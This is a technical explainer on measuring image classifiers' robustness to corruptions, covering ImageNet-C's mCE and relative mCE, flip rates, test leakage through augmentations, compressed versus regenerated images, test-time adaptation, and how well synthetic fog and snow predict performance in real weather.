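From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE falls from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE, the average of the 15 relative CEs, rises from 100 to 105.0. In the bottom row of the table, ResNet-50's error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and 17.9 points lower on corrupted ones. The large drop on corrupted images improves mCE. Relative mCE gets worse because the drop on clean images is slightly larger, which widens the gap between clean and corrupted error from 35.4 points to 37.1.

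Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. The data support a weaker version of this claim. The relative mCE exceeds 100 only because of two corruptions, elastic transformation and JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rises by only 21 and 17 points on these, so the denominators are small and the ratios large. The relative CEs for the other 13 corruptions average 99.8.

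Relative CE also measures the drop in accuracy in percentage points, regardless of how accurate the model was on clean images. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly and 21.1% of corrupted ones, so it keeps 37% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 goes from 76.1% to 39.0% and keeps 51%. The newer network is clearly more robust by the share of accuracy kept, but neither measure is obviously the right one.

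The mCE and relative mCE agree in some cases. DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, has a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8) than ResNet-50. Better accuracy on clean images can't explain this, because DenseNet-121's clean error is higher (25.6%).

### What dividing by AlexNet does

AlexNet's error ranges from 56.5% under brightness to 92.3% under impulse noise. Hard corruptions contribute most to a plain average of error rates. Dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's puts all 15 corruptions on a common scale, where 100 means the model's error equals AlexNet's.

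Dividing by a shared reference's error cannot change which of two models is better on a given corruption, but it can change which has the better average. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which trains networks to predict other networks' mCE from their weights, points out that the division multiplies each corruption's contribution by a constant. The constants differ, so one point of error adds 1.77 points of CE under brightness but only 1.08 under impulse noise. Suppose model A has errors of 30% under brightness and 80% under impulse noise, and model B has 36% and 72%. B has the lower average error (54% against 55%), but A has the lower average CE (69.9 against 70.9).

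The weights come from one network's errors and are unrelated to how much harm a mistake does. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that gets everything wrong, which makes mCE the plain average error. But scores from different baselines are not comparable. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on corrupted Tamil handwriting, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN, a much better network than AlexNet. It reports a score of 1.85 (185 on the usual scale) for MnasNet, a small network that is over 97% accurate on clean characters. The score means that MnasNet makes nearly twice as many mistakes as VGG16-BN on corrupted characters, but not whether that number is large or small.

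Average accuracy is better for showing how many pictures a model gets right, since readers can easily mistake an mCE of 76.7 for an error rate of 76.7%. It is also better for new datasets that have no agreed reference errors, and for comparisons where the reference model makes so few mistakes that the ratios vary widely. mCE is still useful for comparing against the many ImageNet-C results that already use it.

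AlexNet's mean error is 78.9%, so a one-point drop in mCE corresponds to a rise of about 0.8 points in average accuracy, if the model's gains are spread fairly evenly over the corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for its training method, which lowers a ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points, from 76.7 to 72.4, and raises its average accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.5 points, from 39.2% to 42.7%.

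### What a single mean can hide

Two models with the same mCE can have very different weaknesses. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues) lists the CEs of many versions of ResNet-50, and the family averages below are calculated from them. One version was trained on pictures with speckle noise, one of the four extra corruptions. Another has squeeze-and-excitation layers, which let the network turn its internal channels up or down for each picture. The last was trained on adversarial pictures.

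| ResNet-50 version | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 |
| Speckle noise in training | 68.3 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 73.3 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 68.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| Adversarial training | 94.0 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 103.5 | 88.5 |

Training with speckle noise and adding squeeze-and-excitation give almost the same mCE, but their gains are spread differently across the corruptions. Nearly three quarters of the gain from speckle noise comes from the three noise corruptions. Compared with ordinary training, the speckle-trained model's CE stays at 66 on fog and 57 on brightness, and falls only from 78 to 76 on snow. Someone who chose this model for snowy roads because of its mCE would therefore gain little.

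The adversarially trained network does better than AlexNet on average but worse in fog, where its CE of 118 corresponds to an error of about 97%.

The ranking of the best models can also change with the type of corruption. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, scored 51.7 overall after pretraining on Instagram pictures and 44.5 after training on heavily altered ImageNet pictures (lower is better). In fog, however, the Instagram model did better, with a CE of 42 against 47.

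Adding up the errors at the five severities also hides how abruptly a model fails. Errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% give the same CE as errors of 10, 10, 10, 60 and 60%, though the second model breaks down suddenly at severity 4. The severity at which accuracy drops can differ between similar corruptions. *SwordBench* reports that CLIP's accuracy visibly starts to drop at severity 3 under Gaussian noise but at severity 4 under shot noise.

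Averaging over diverse corruptions is useful because it exposes remedies that help with some corruptions but do harm on others. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard noise-removal filter to the images before classifying them, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses the tested model itself as the baseline instead of AlexNet. It divides the model's drop in accuracy by the accuracy the model gains from seeing the picture. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answers 88.4% of the questions in MMBench, a general picture-understanding test, and 48.2 points of that depend on the picture. Averaged over 133 altered versions of the test, the model loses only 3.9% of this visual gain, or about two points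 of accuracy. In the worst version it loses 26.3 points.

Saxena and colleagues therefore report the largest drop, along with the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. In their results, higher severity is not always harder. Models lose 8.1 points on average to low-severity frosted glass blur, but 1.6 to a strong reduction in brightness. For ImageNet-C, the simplest way to avoid hiding large drops is to publish all 15 corruption errors beside the mean.

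### Flip rates on ImageNet-P

Each sequence in ImageNet-P, the companion dataset for prediction stability, has more than 30 frames, in which the photograph gradually slides, tilts, brightens or gathers snow. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class changes (for noise, each frame is compared with the clean first one). Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and averaging over the ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate, or mFR. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0. The true label isn't used, so a network that classifies a frog as a ship in every frame has a flip probability of zero on that sequence. A more stable network can also be less accurate. VGG-19, an older network, is worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7) but more stable on ImageNet-P (66.9 against 72.8).

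### Scores from 2019 to 2026

The first two results in the next table come from Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper, and the 2021 results come from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues. The 2025 scores come from *DINOv3*, which introduced a 7-billion-parameter vision model of the same name, and the 2026 scores come from Yang and colleagues.

| Year | Model | Training | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
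| 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| 2019 | ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 21.0 | 62.2 |
| 2021 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, altered with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| 2021 | ResNeXt-101 | Instagram pictures, then ImageNet | 17.8 | 51.7 |
| 2021 | ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet, altered with DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | Pictures with text; last layer on ImageNet | 10.9 | 30.0 |
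| 2025 | DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures; last layer on ImageNet | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| 2025 | PEcore | Pictures with text; last layer on ImageNet | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures; last layer on ImageNet | 11.6 | 19.6 |
| 2026 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet, modern recipe | 19.3 | 66.5 |
| 2026 | ResNet-50 | The same, with Suppress and Diversify | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| 2026 | ConvNeXt-base | ImageNet, modern recipe | 16.0 | 53.6 |
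| 2026 | ConvNeXt-base | The same, with Suppress and Diversify | 17.1 | 50.7 |

The gains in 2021 came largely from altering the training pictures. AugMix blends several simple edits of a picture, such as rotations and colour changes. DeepAugment passes each picture through an image-processing network with scrambled weights, which produces odd distortions. Together they cut ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points and left its error on clean images almost unchanged.

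The low scores of 2025 belong to very large models trained on far more than ImageNet. The testers froze each model and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. They also used larger pictures, 448 or 512 pixels across, so the comparison with older networks at 224 pixels isn't strict. If DINOv3 made 19.6% as many mistakes as AlexNet on every corruption, its average error would be about 15.5%, some four points above its clean error. For ResNet-50 the difference is 37 points. Among these large models, clean accuracy is no longer a good guide to mCE. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 on clean pictures, but its mCE is six points worse. It is hard to tell from the scores how much of the large models' success comes from real fog, snow and blur in their training pictures.

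Work on smaller networks continues. Early in training, the method of Yang and colleagues finds the filters in a network's first stage whose output changes least when an image is corrupted. It keeps the most stable half and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of them. With a modern training recipe, this lowers ResNet-50's mCE by five points to 61.5, but also lowers clean accuracy by about one point. That mCE is still much worse than the 53.6 that DeepAugment and AugMix achieved with the same architecture five years earlier.

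Differences of a few points between papers may come from the training code alone. Hendrycks and colleagues got 80.6 instead of 76.7 when they trained a ResNet-50 in a different codebase. A gain of that size is more convincing when one team trained both models the same way.

### Scores that share a name

Some recent papers use "mCE" for a different calculation. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), on combining the predictions of several networks, averages over 19 corruptions, including the four meant for tuning. It then subtracts the clean error from the mCE to measure how much a model degrades, which makes sense only if the mCE is a plain error rate. If the mCE were calculated by dividing by AlexNet's errors, the subtraction would give ResNet-50 a loss of 52.8 points (76.7 minus 23.9), but its error rises by 37.1 points.

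Other papers report accuracy under different conditions. *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (2026) reports mean corruption accuracy for ImageNet-C and leaves it out of the average over altered test sets, because the other sets use ordinary top-1 accuracy. Yang and colleagues switch to accuracy at severity 5 alone when they test models that adapt during use, so those results are not comparable with their averages over all five severities.

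*Later Is Better* (2026), a study of making vision models faster, also uses only severity 5. It tests on two newer sets of synthetic corruptions, with 5,000 pictures per corruption instead of 50,000, so the method's gain of 0.26 points under one type of noise amounts to 13 pictures.

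## Keeping the robustness test valid

A robustness score can mislead even when the tester follows the scoring formulas exactly, because it also depends on the model's training data, which copy of the corrupted images the tester used, the size of those images, and whether the model may adjust itself during the test. Under heavy noise, one network discussed below has an accuracy of 57% when a program corrupts the images in memory, but 10% when the program loads the published files.

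### Training on the test's own corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich restrict training data so that the test's corruptions are new to the classifier. Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other collection of pictures. They may also use standard alterations such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions from outside the test, such as uniform noise. They should avoid training on the test's corruptions, and should declare it if they do. The 2018 preprint was stricter and ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Under the later wording, a model trained on fog can still have a legitimate ImageNet-C score, so readers have to look for the declaration.

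The rule is based partly on older experiments in which networks trained on one kind of blur did not become good at handling other kinds. A high score on a corruption used in training is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will handle a new one.

Leaving the training corruption out of the test average is not enough if similar corruptions stay in, as results from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) illustrate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise of random strength and compared it with an ordinarily trained copy. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, and average accuracy on 11 other corruptions rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. But about two thirds of the gain in that average came from shot noise and impulse noise, which closely resemble Gaussian noise. Over the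 remaining nine types the gain was 3.0 points, and in fog the noise-trained network did worse than the ordinary one (54.0% against 60.0%).

Tuning can also leak the test into a model, even if no corrupted picture enters training. The four extra corruption types exist to prevent this, but recent work does not always use them. Yang and colleagues' method keeps a network's most stable filters, and it needs some altered pictures to identify them. They compared seven ways of altering the pictures and reported accuracy on ImageNet-C for each. With random colour changes, a ResNet-18 reached 33.2%, barely above the 32.9% it had without the method. With a mixture of contrast changes and noise, which they adopted, it reached 34.9%. Contrast and noise are both in ImageNet-C. The leak is mild, because the altered pictures only guide the choice of filters, but most of the gain depends on which alteration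 they picked.

The four tuning types also have a weakness. One of them is speckle noise, and training on it helps mainly with the test's three noise corruptions, as we saw with the ResNet-50 in the previous section. Tuning on speckle noise is therefore partly tuning on the test's Gaussian noise.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Many robustness methods rely on data augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. Researchers usually leave out any alteration that also appears in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this leaves a loophole. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures overlaid with altered copies of themselves. None of the training pictures had motion blur, yet networks trained with shifted or rotated copies did much better on motion blur than a network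 trained on clean pictures. A picture overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks much like a blurred one. Networks trained with copies whose colours had been changed showed no such gain.

They then measured this resemblance. Their method uses the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$. An alteration $t$ is represented by the average change it causes in that list:

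$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the gap between the average corrupted result and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations $a$:

$$d=\min_{a}\;\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

The formula takes the closest sample instead of the average because networks learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. Error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. An augmentation method that only occasionally produces something resembling frost can therefore still prepare a network for frost.

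Across 512 combinations of nine basic edits, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including snow (0.65), frost (0.66) and fog (0.68). It was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-C̄). They created 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles and patterned noises, and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They made these choices before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they could not favour corruptions on which a particular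 method fails.

The table gives the average error of a ResNet-50 on both sets in percent. The last two columns give the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures in other visual styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
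| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score about the same on ImageNet-C but differ by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar, where Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth of its gain over ordinary training and AugMix keeps three fifths. The gains in the last three rows are less exact because other teams trained those networks with different settings.

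The new corruptions are not simply harder. Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, and three did better on the new set, while the other two changed by about a point or less. But ImageNet-C-bar's averages depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten, a fine-grained noise and the checkerboard, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would score about the same as ordinary training, at 57.2% and 57.3% against 57.4%. None of the ten imitates snow, frost or fog, so the set is a check on overfitting and is of little use for measuring robustness to weather.

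Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions into training, tuning and test sets, as is done with data in machine learning, and making the sets clearly different from one another. By their measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruption types are too similar to the test corruptions to serve as the tuning set.

Yang and colleagues tested their method on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, and the results varied by model. On an ordinary ResNet-50, mCE fell by 4.3 on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. On a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, it fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-C and rose by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar. The gains were almost equal for ConvNeXt-base, and VGG19 gained more on ImageNet-C-bar (3.5 against 1.9). Testing on ImageNet-C alone would not have shown which of these improvements were general.

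### Training on fog, testing on snow

Some researchers now split a list of corruptions themselves and openly train on part of it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESBev* for driving systems that combine images from six cameras into an overhead map of the road. They trained an add-on module on fog, excess brightness, lost camera frames and two kinds of adversarial attack. They tested it on those five disturbances and, with results in separate tables, on five left out of training: snow, darkness, noise, crashed cameras and a third attack.

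The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas covered by vehicles, as a percentage of their combined area. With one of the base models, it rose from 10.0 to 29.0 on the familiar disturbances and from 9.2 to 28.8 on the unfamiliar ones, compared with 33.0 on clean images. In snow, it rose from 10.3 to 28.4.

However, snow may be more familiar than it sounds. Zhuo and colleagues make snow by drawing flakes over the picture and lowering its contrast, and fog also lowers contrast. Their bright and dark conditions multiply the pixel values by different factors, and a crashed camera or a lost frame removes some of the six views. Noise is the best test of the five because it does not closely resemble any of the training disturbances, and the module still raised the score under noise from 8.6 to 28.3.

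This success probably comes from using video. The module predicts the current scene from the previous moment and the car's own movement, then corrects the prediction with the current pictures. Without the correction step, it still scored 26.7 on the familiar disturbances, compared with 29.0 for the full module. Because it relies so heavily on the previous moment, it has less need to learn what each corruption looks like. ImageNet photographs have no previous moment, so the result does not suggest that training an ordinary classifier on fog would prepare it for snow.

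### Published files and regenerated pictures

The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and testing on them can give very different accuracy from testing on pictures corrupted in memory. The noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues correctly classified 57% of pictures with severity 5 Gaussian noise in memory, but only 10% of the published files. It recognized a space shuttle in one noisy picture with 99% confidence but classified the compressed version as a submarine, although people can hardly see a difference between the two. Averaged over the five severities, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 27.2 points in memory but only 3.7 points on the files. The network had apparently learned to cope with a very specific kind of noise, and compression changed that noise enough to undo most of the benefit.

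The choice can also hide harm. The next table gives the accuracy of both networks in fog, in percent.

| Fog severity | In memory: ordinary | In memory: noise-trained | Files: ordinary | Files: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 60.4 | 56.5 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 58.1 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

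When the images are tested in memory, noise training lowers accuracy in fog by an average of 5.9 points. On the compressed files, the two networks score almost the same, 52.3% and 52.4%, because compression reduces the ordinary network's accuracy much more. A tester who had only the files would conclude that noise training does no harm in fog.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats corruptions generated in memory and those loaded from the published files as different tests. Its list of 38 corruptions includes 18 types in both versions. The in-memory versions use new, faster code, so an accuracy gap between the two can come from the code as well as from compression. A tester can separate these causes by saving the regenerated pictures as JPEGs and testing again. If accuracy then matches that on the published files, compression explains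 the gap.

The files are the right choice for comparison with published mCE scores, because Hendrycks and Dietterich used them for their own results. Mintun and colleagues corrupted their images in memory, so the 58.1% error of their ordinary ResNet-50 is not directly comparable with the 61.0% in the previous section. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its files store pixel values without compression.

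### Small pictures

Ford and colleagues' experiments support the warning about 32-pixel images in Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2018 preprint. Training with Gaussian noise of the same maximum strength on both datasets raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C by 7.6 points but lowered it on CIFAR-10-C by 1.6 points, from 76.3% to 74.7%. Accuracy in fog fell by 5.9 points on ImageNet and 38.6 on CIFAR-10. The two networks had different designs, which may explain part of the difference, but strong noise also destroys much more of a small image. With a quarter of the noise strength, the CIFAR-10 average rose to 81.2%. Noise strength tuned on CIFAR-10 may therefore not suit ImageNet.

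The ranking of methods changes with image size too. In the results of Mintun and colleagues, AugMix removes 59% of the errors on CIFAR-10-C and 15% on ImageNet-C. It beats Patch Gaussian by 5.9 points on the small CIFAR images, but the two are level on the larger ImageNet ones. CIFAR-10-C is useful for first experiments that need little compute, but a claim about photographs of ordinary size needs a test at that size.

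Two papers can both average over 15 corruptions but use different lists. Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C average covers 15 corruptions, the usual number, but it includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur from the tuning set and leaves out Gaussian noise and frost.

### Models that adapt during the test

In all the tests so far, the model stays fixed while it classifies the corrupted pictures. Test-time adaptation lets the model update itself as the pictures arrive, without seeing their labels. This can be realistic, since a camera in fog takes plenty of foggy pictures, but the score then measures how well a model copes with fog after some exposure to it, rather than how well a fixed model does.

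The simplest version concerns batch normalisation, a step inside many networks, including ResNet-50, that puts internal values on a common scale:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $z$ is a value in one internal channel, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are that channel's mean and standard deviation. A fixed model uses the mean and standard deviation from its clean training pictures. Fog makes every picture paler and lowers its contrast, so the stored values no longer fit. Adaptation recomputes them from the current batch of foggy pictures and leaves the network's other weights unchanged. Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that this alone can reduce corruption error significantly.

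Later methods also change weights. Tent adjusts them to reduce the entropy (uncertainty) of the network's predictions. EATA does the same but skips pictures on which the prediction looks unreliable. In the 2026 tests of Yang and colleagues, at severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the batch-normalisation method reached an accuracy of 31.5%, Tent 37.3% and EATA 42.1%. Comparing these figures with the 39.2% that an unadapted ResNet-50 averages over all five severities would wrongly suggest that the batch-normalisation method and Tent reduce accuracy.

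Two tests at the same severity can still differ in whether they reset the model between corruptions. Yang and colleagues run each model through the corruptions one after another without a reset, in batches of 64 images. *Tempora* (2026) also tests Tent at severity 5 with batches of 64, but restores the original model before each new corruption. Without a reset, errors can build up, and what the model learned from noise can help or hurt its performance on snow. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) checks for slow decline by repeating the usual sequence of corruptions 20 times.

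The makeup of each batch also matters. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) separates "mild" tests from "wild" ones, in which pictures arrive one at a time, several corruptions are mixed, or the balance of classes shifts. Statistics from one picture are unreliable, and statistics from a foggy batch of only frogs reflect the frogs as well as the fog. A tester can create this kind of class imbalance by accident. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a program that loads them class by class without shuffling fills a batch of 64 with only two or three classes. The adaptation method may then fail for a reason unrelated to the corruption.

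A good average can include conditions in which adaptation does nothing or lowers accuracy, so *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares batch-normalisation adaptation, Tent and a version of EATA with a fixed model on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. Batch-normalisation adaptation and EATA improved steadily with larger batches, whereas Tent's accuracy went up and down. None of the three collapsed over a stream of 256 batches without a reset.

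Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* therefore scores nine methods under time limits, on hardware where a fixed ResNet-50 needs about 39 milliseconds per batch. A method that gains several points may still be of little use in a car if it can't keep up with the camera.

### What a report should state

Chance affects these results too. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 eight times with their method, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. A single run could land anywhere in that range, so the number of runs belongs in the report along with the following:

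- **Training data:** every picture collection and every augmentation, with a note on any that match or resemble the test corruptions.
- **Tuning:** the pictures that decided the settings, and whether any ImageNet-C score influenced a choice.
- **Held-out corruptions:** results on a second, dissimilar set such as ImageNet-C-bar, if the method uses augmentation.
- **Pictures:** the published files or regenerated ones, the code that made them, any compression, and the size in pixels.
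- **Adaptation:** whether the model changes during the test and, if so, the batch size, the order and class balance of the pictures, when the model resets, and the score of a fixed model on the same pictures.
- **Scores:** the clean error, the severities tested, and the error on each corruption beside the average.

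## Checking what a score says about real weather

Even a carefully run robustness test uses computer-generated snow and fog, and its scores predict performance in real weather better for some types of weather than for others. In the most direct comparison so far, models that did well on generated snow usually did well on real snow, but scores on generated fog were a poor guide to performance in real fog.

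### Distance in real fog

Fog droplets scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight into the lens. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model of this process to add fog to street photographs:

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t)\qquad\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is a pixel's value in clear weather, $I$ is its value in fog, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance $d$ to the object increases, at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient $\beta$, which is higher in thicker fog.

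Visibility is the distance at which $t$ drops to 5%, or $2.996/\beta$. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 km, which means $\beta$ is at least 0.003 per metre. The table uses $\beta=0.03$, which gives a visibility of 100 m, and the same two grey pixels as before, with values of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Distance | Light that reaches the camera | Gap between the two pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 97% | 0.58 |
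| 10 m | 74% | 0.44 |
| 46 m | 25% | 0.15 |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.03 |

The fog in ImageNet-C does not vary with distance. At severity 5 it shrinks the gap to 0.15 everywhere, as if every object stood 46 m away in this fog. That is too much for a frog photographed from 1 m and too little for a truck at 100 m. Real fog would obscure the frog this much only if visibility were about 2 m.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes ImageNet-C's generated fog as an algorithm for stress-testing models, not a weather simulation. In driving research, by contrast, the strength of the fog has a physical meaning, such as visibility in metres. But the optical model behind that fog is also simplified, because it assumes equally thick fog everywhere and constant light from the sky, which generally holds only by day. It also lacks the drifting patches that occur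 in real fog and in ImageNet-C's version.

### Corruptions that use distance

The optical model requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Sakaridis and colleagues used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken with two cameras side by side, because an object's shift between the two views gives its distance. Some of these distances are wrong or missing, so the program divides each picture into about 2,000 small patches, fits a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable values, and fills in the remaining patches from nearby ones of similar colour. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 pictures.

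Errors in the distances still leave visible flaws in the fog. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids these flaws by rendering whole streets on a computer, so the exact distance to everything in the scene is known.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, extended the idea to ordinary photographs and other defects. Most of their 20 corruptions depend on the geometry of the scene. Fog thickens with distance, motion blur smears near objects more than far ones, and focus blur leaves one part of the scene sharp. Because ImageNet has no distance data, they estimated distances with MiDaS, a network that predicts them from a single picture.

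"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" reports two checks on the realism of its image corruptions. The first compared a model's errors on 1,280 images corrupted using estimated distances with its errors when the true distances were used, and found a correlation of 0.79 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The second compared the model's errors on 200 images under the paper's focus blur and under the same effect made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial video program, and found a correlation of 0.80. Neither check involved real fog, and fog is the only weather corruption in the set, which has no snow or frost.

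Kar and colleagues matched their severity levels to the older benchmark's by measuring how much each picture changes, so a given severity of their fog does not correspond to a fixed visibility in metres.

The ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, ranks models in roughly the same order as ImageNet-C, but robustness methods tend to improve scores less on it. In 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, their training method improved mCE on both benchmarks for all ten networks below, by an average of 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.7 on ImageNet-3DCC.

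| Network | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| VGG19 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| AugMix training | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| TrivialAugment training | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Mixup training | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 5.0 | 1.4 |

### Early comparisons with real photographs

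*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* covers 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the study uses a measure that removes this advantage, called effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-b\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is $\text{acc}_2 - b(\text{acc}_1)$, where $\text{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the usual test pictures, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and $b$ is a curve fitted to models with ordinary training that predicts the second accuracy from the first. If such models typically score 70% on the changed pictures when they score 80% on the usual ones, a model that scores 80% on the usual pictures and 73% on the changed ones has an effective robustness of 3 points.

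Effective robustness to generated corruptions was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, with a correlation of 0.24. This is a reason not to treat a corruption score as a measure of robustness in general. The study doesn't show whether performance in generated fog predicts performance in real fog, because none of its natural test sets isolates weather. It also averaged over many corruptions, and some single ones, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than others did.

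Hendrycks and colleagues replied with a narrower test. They compared ten networks' errors on 1,000 blurry photographs they had collected from Flickr with the same networks' errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. Every type of method that helped with generated blur also helped with real blur. The correlation between the two sets of errors, calculated from their published error rates, is 0.87.

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error on generated blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but its error on real blur by only 7 points, from 58.7% to 51.7%. This combination was the best method on both kinds of blur, but its benefit was almost three times as large on generated blur. The real photographs also showed different scenes from the ImageNet pictures, so something other than blur may have caused part of the remaining error.

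### Generated and real weather compared

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models' scores on synthetic corruptions correlate with their scores in real weather. The models perform semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. All of them trained on Cityscapes, for which the benchmark lists 26 combinations of network designs. The score was the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. The researchers scored the models on the Cityscapes validation pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3. They then scored the same models on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and correlated the two sets of scores.

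| Generated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The result for snow is surprisingly good given that the generated pictures look quite different from real snowfall, with flakes in the air but no snow on the road. Brightness does badly because the corruption lightens a picture, while night darkens it.

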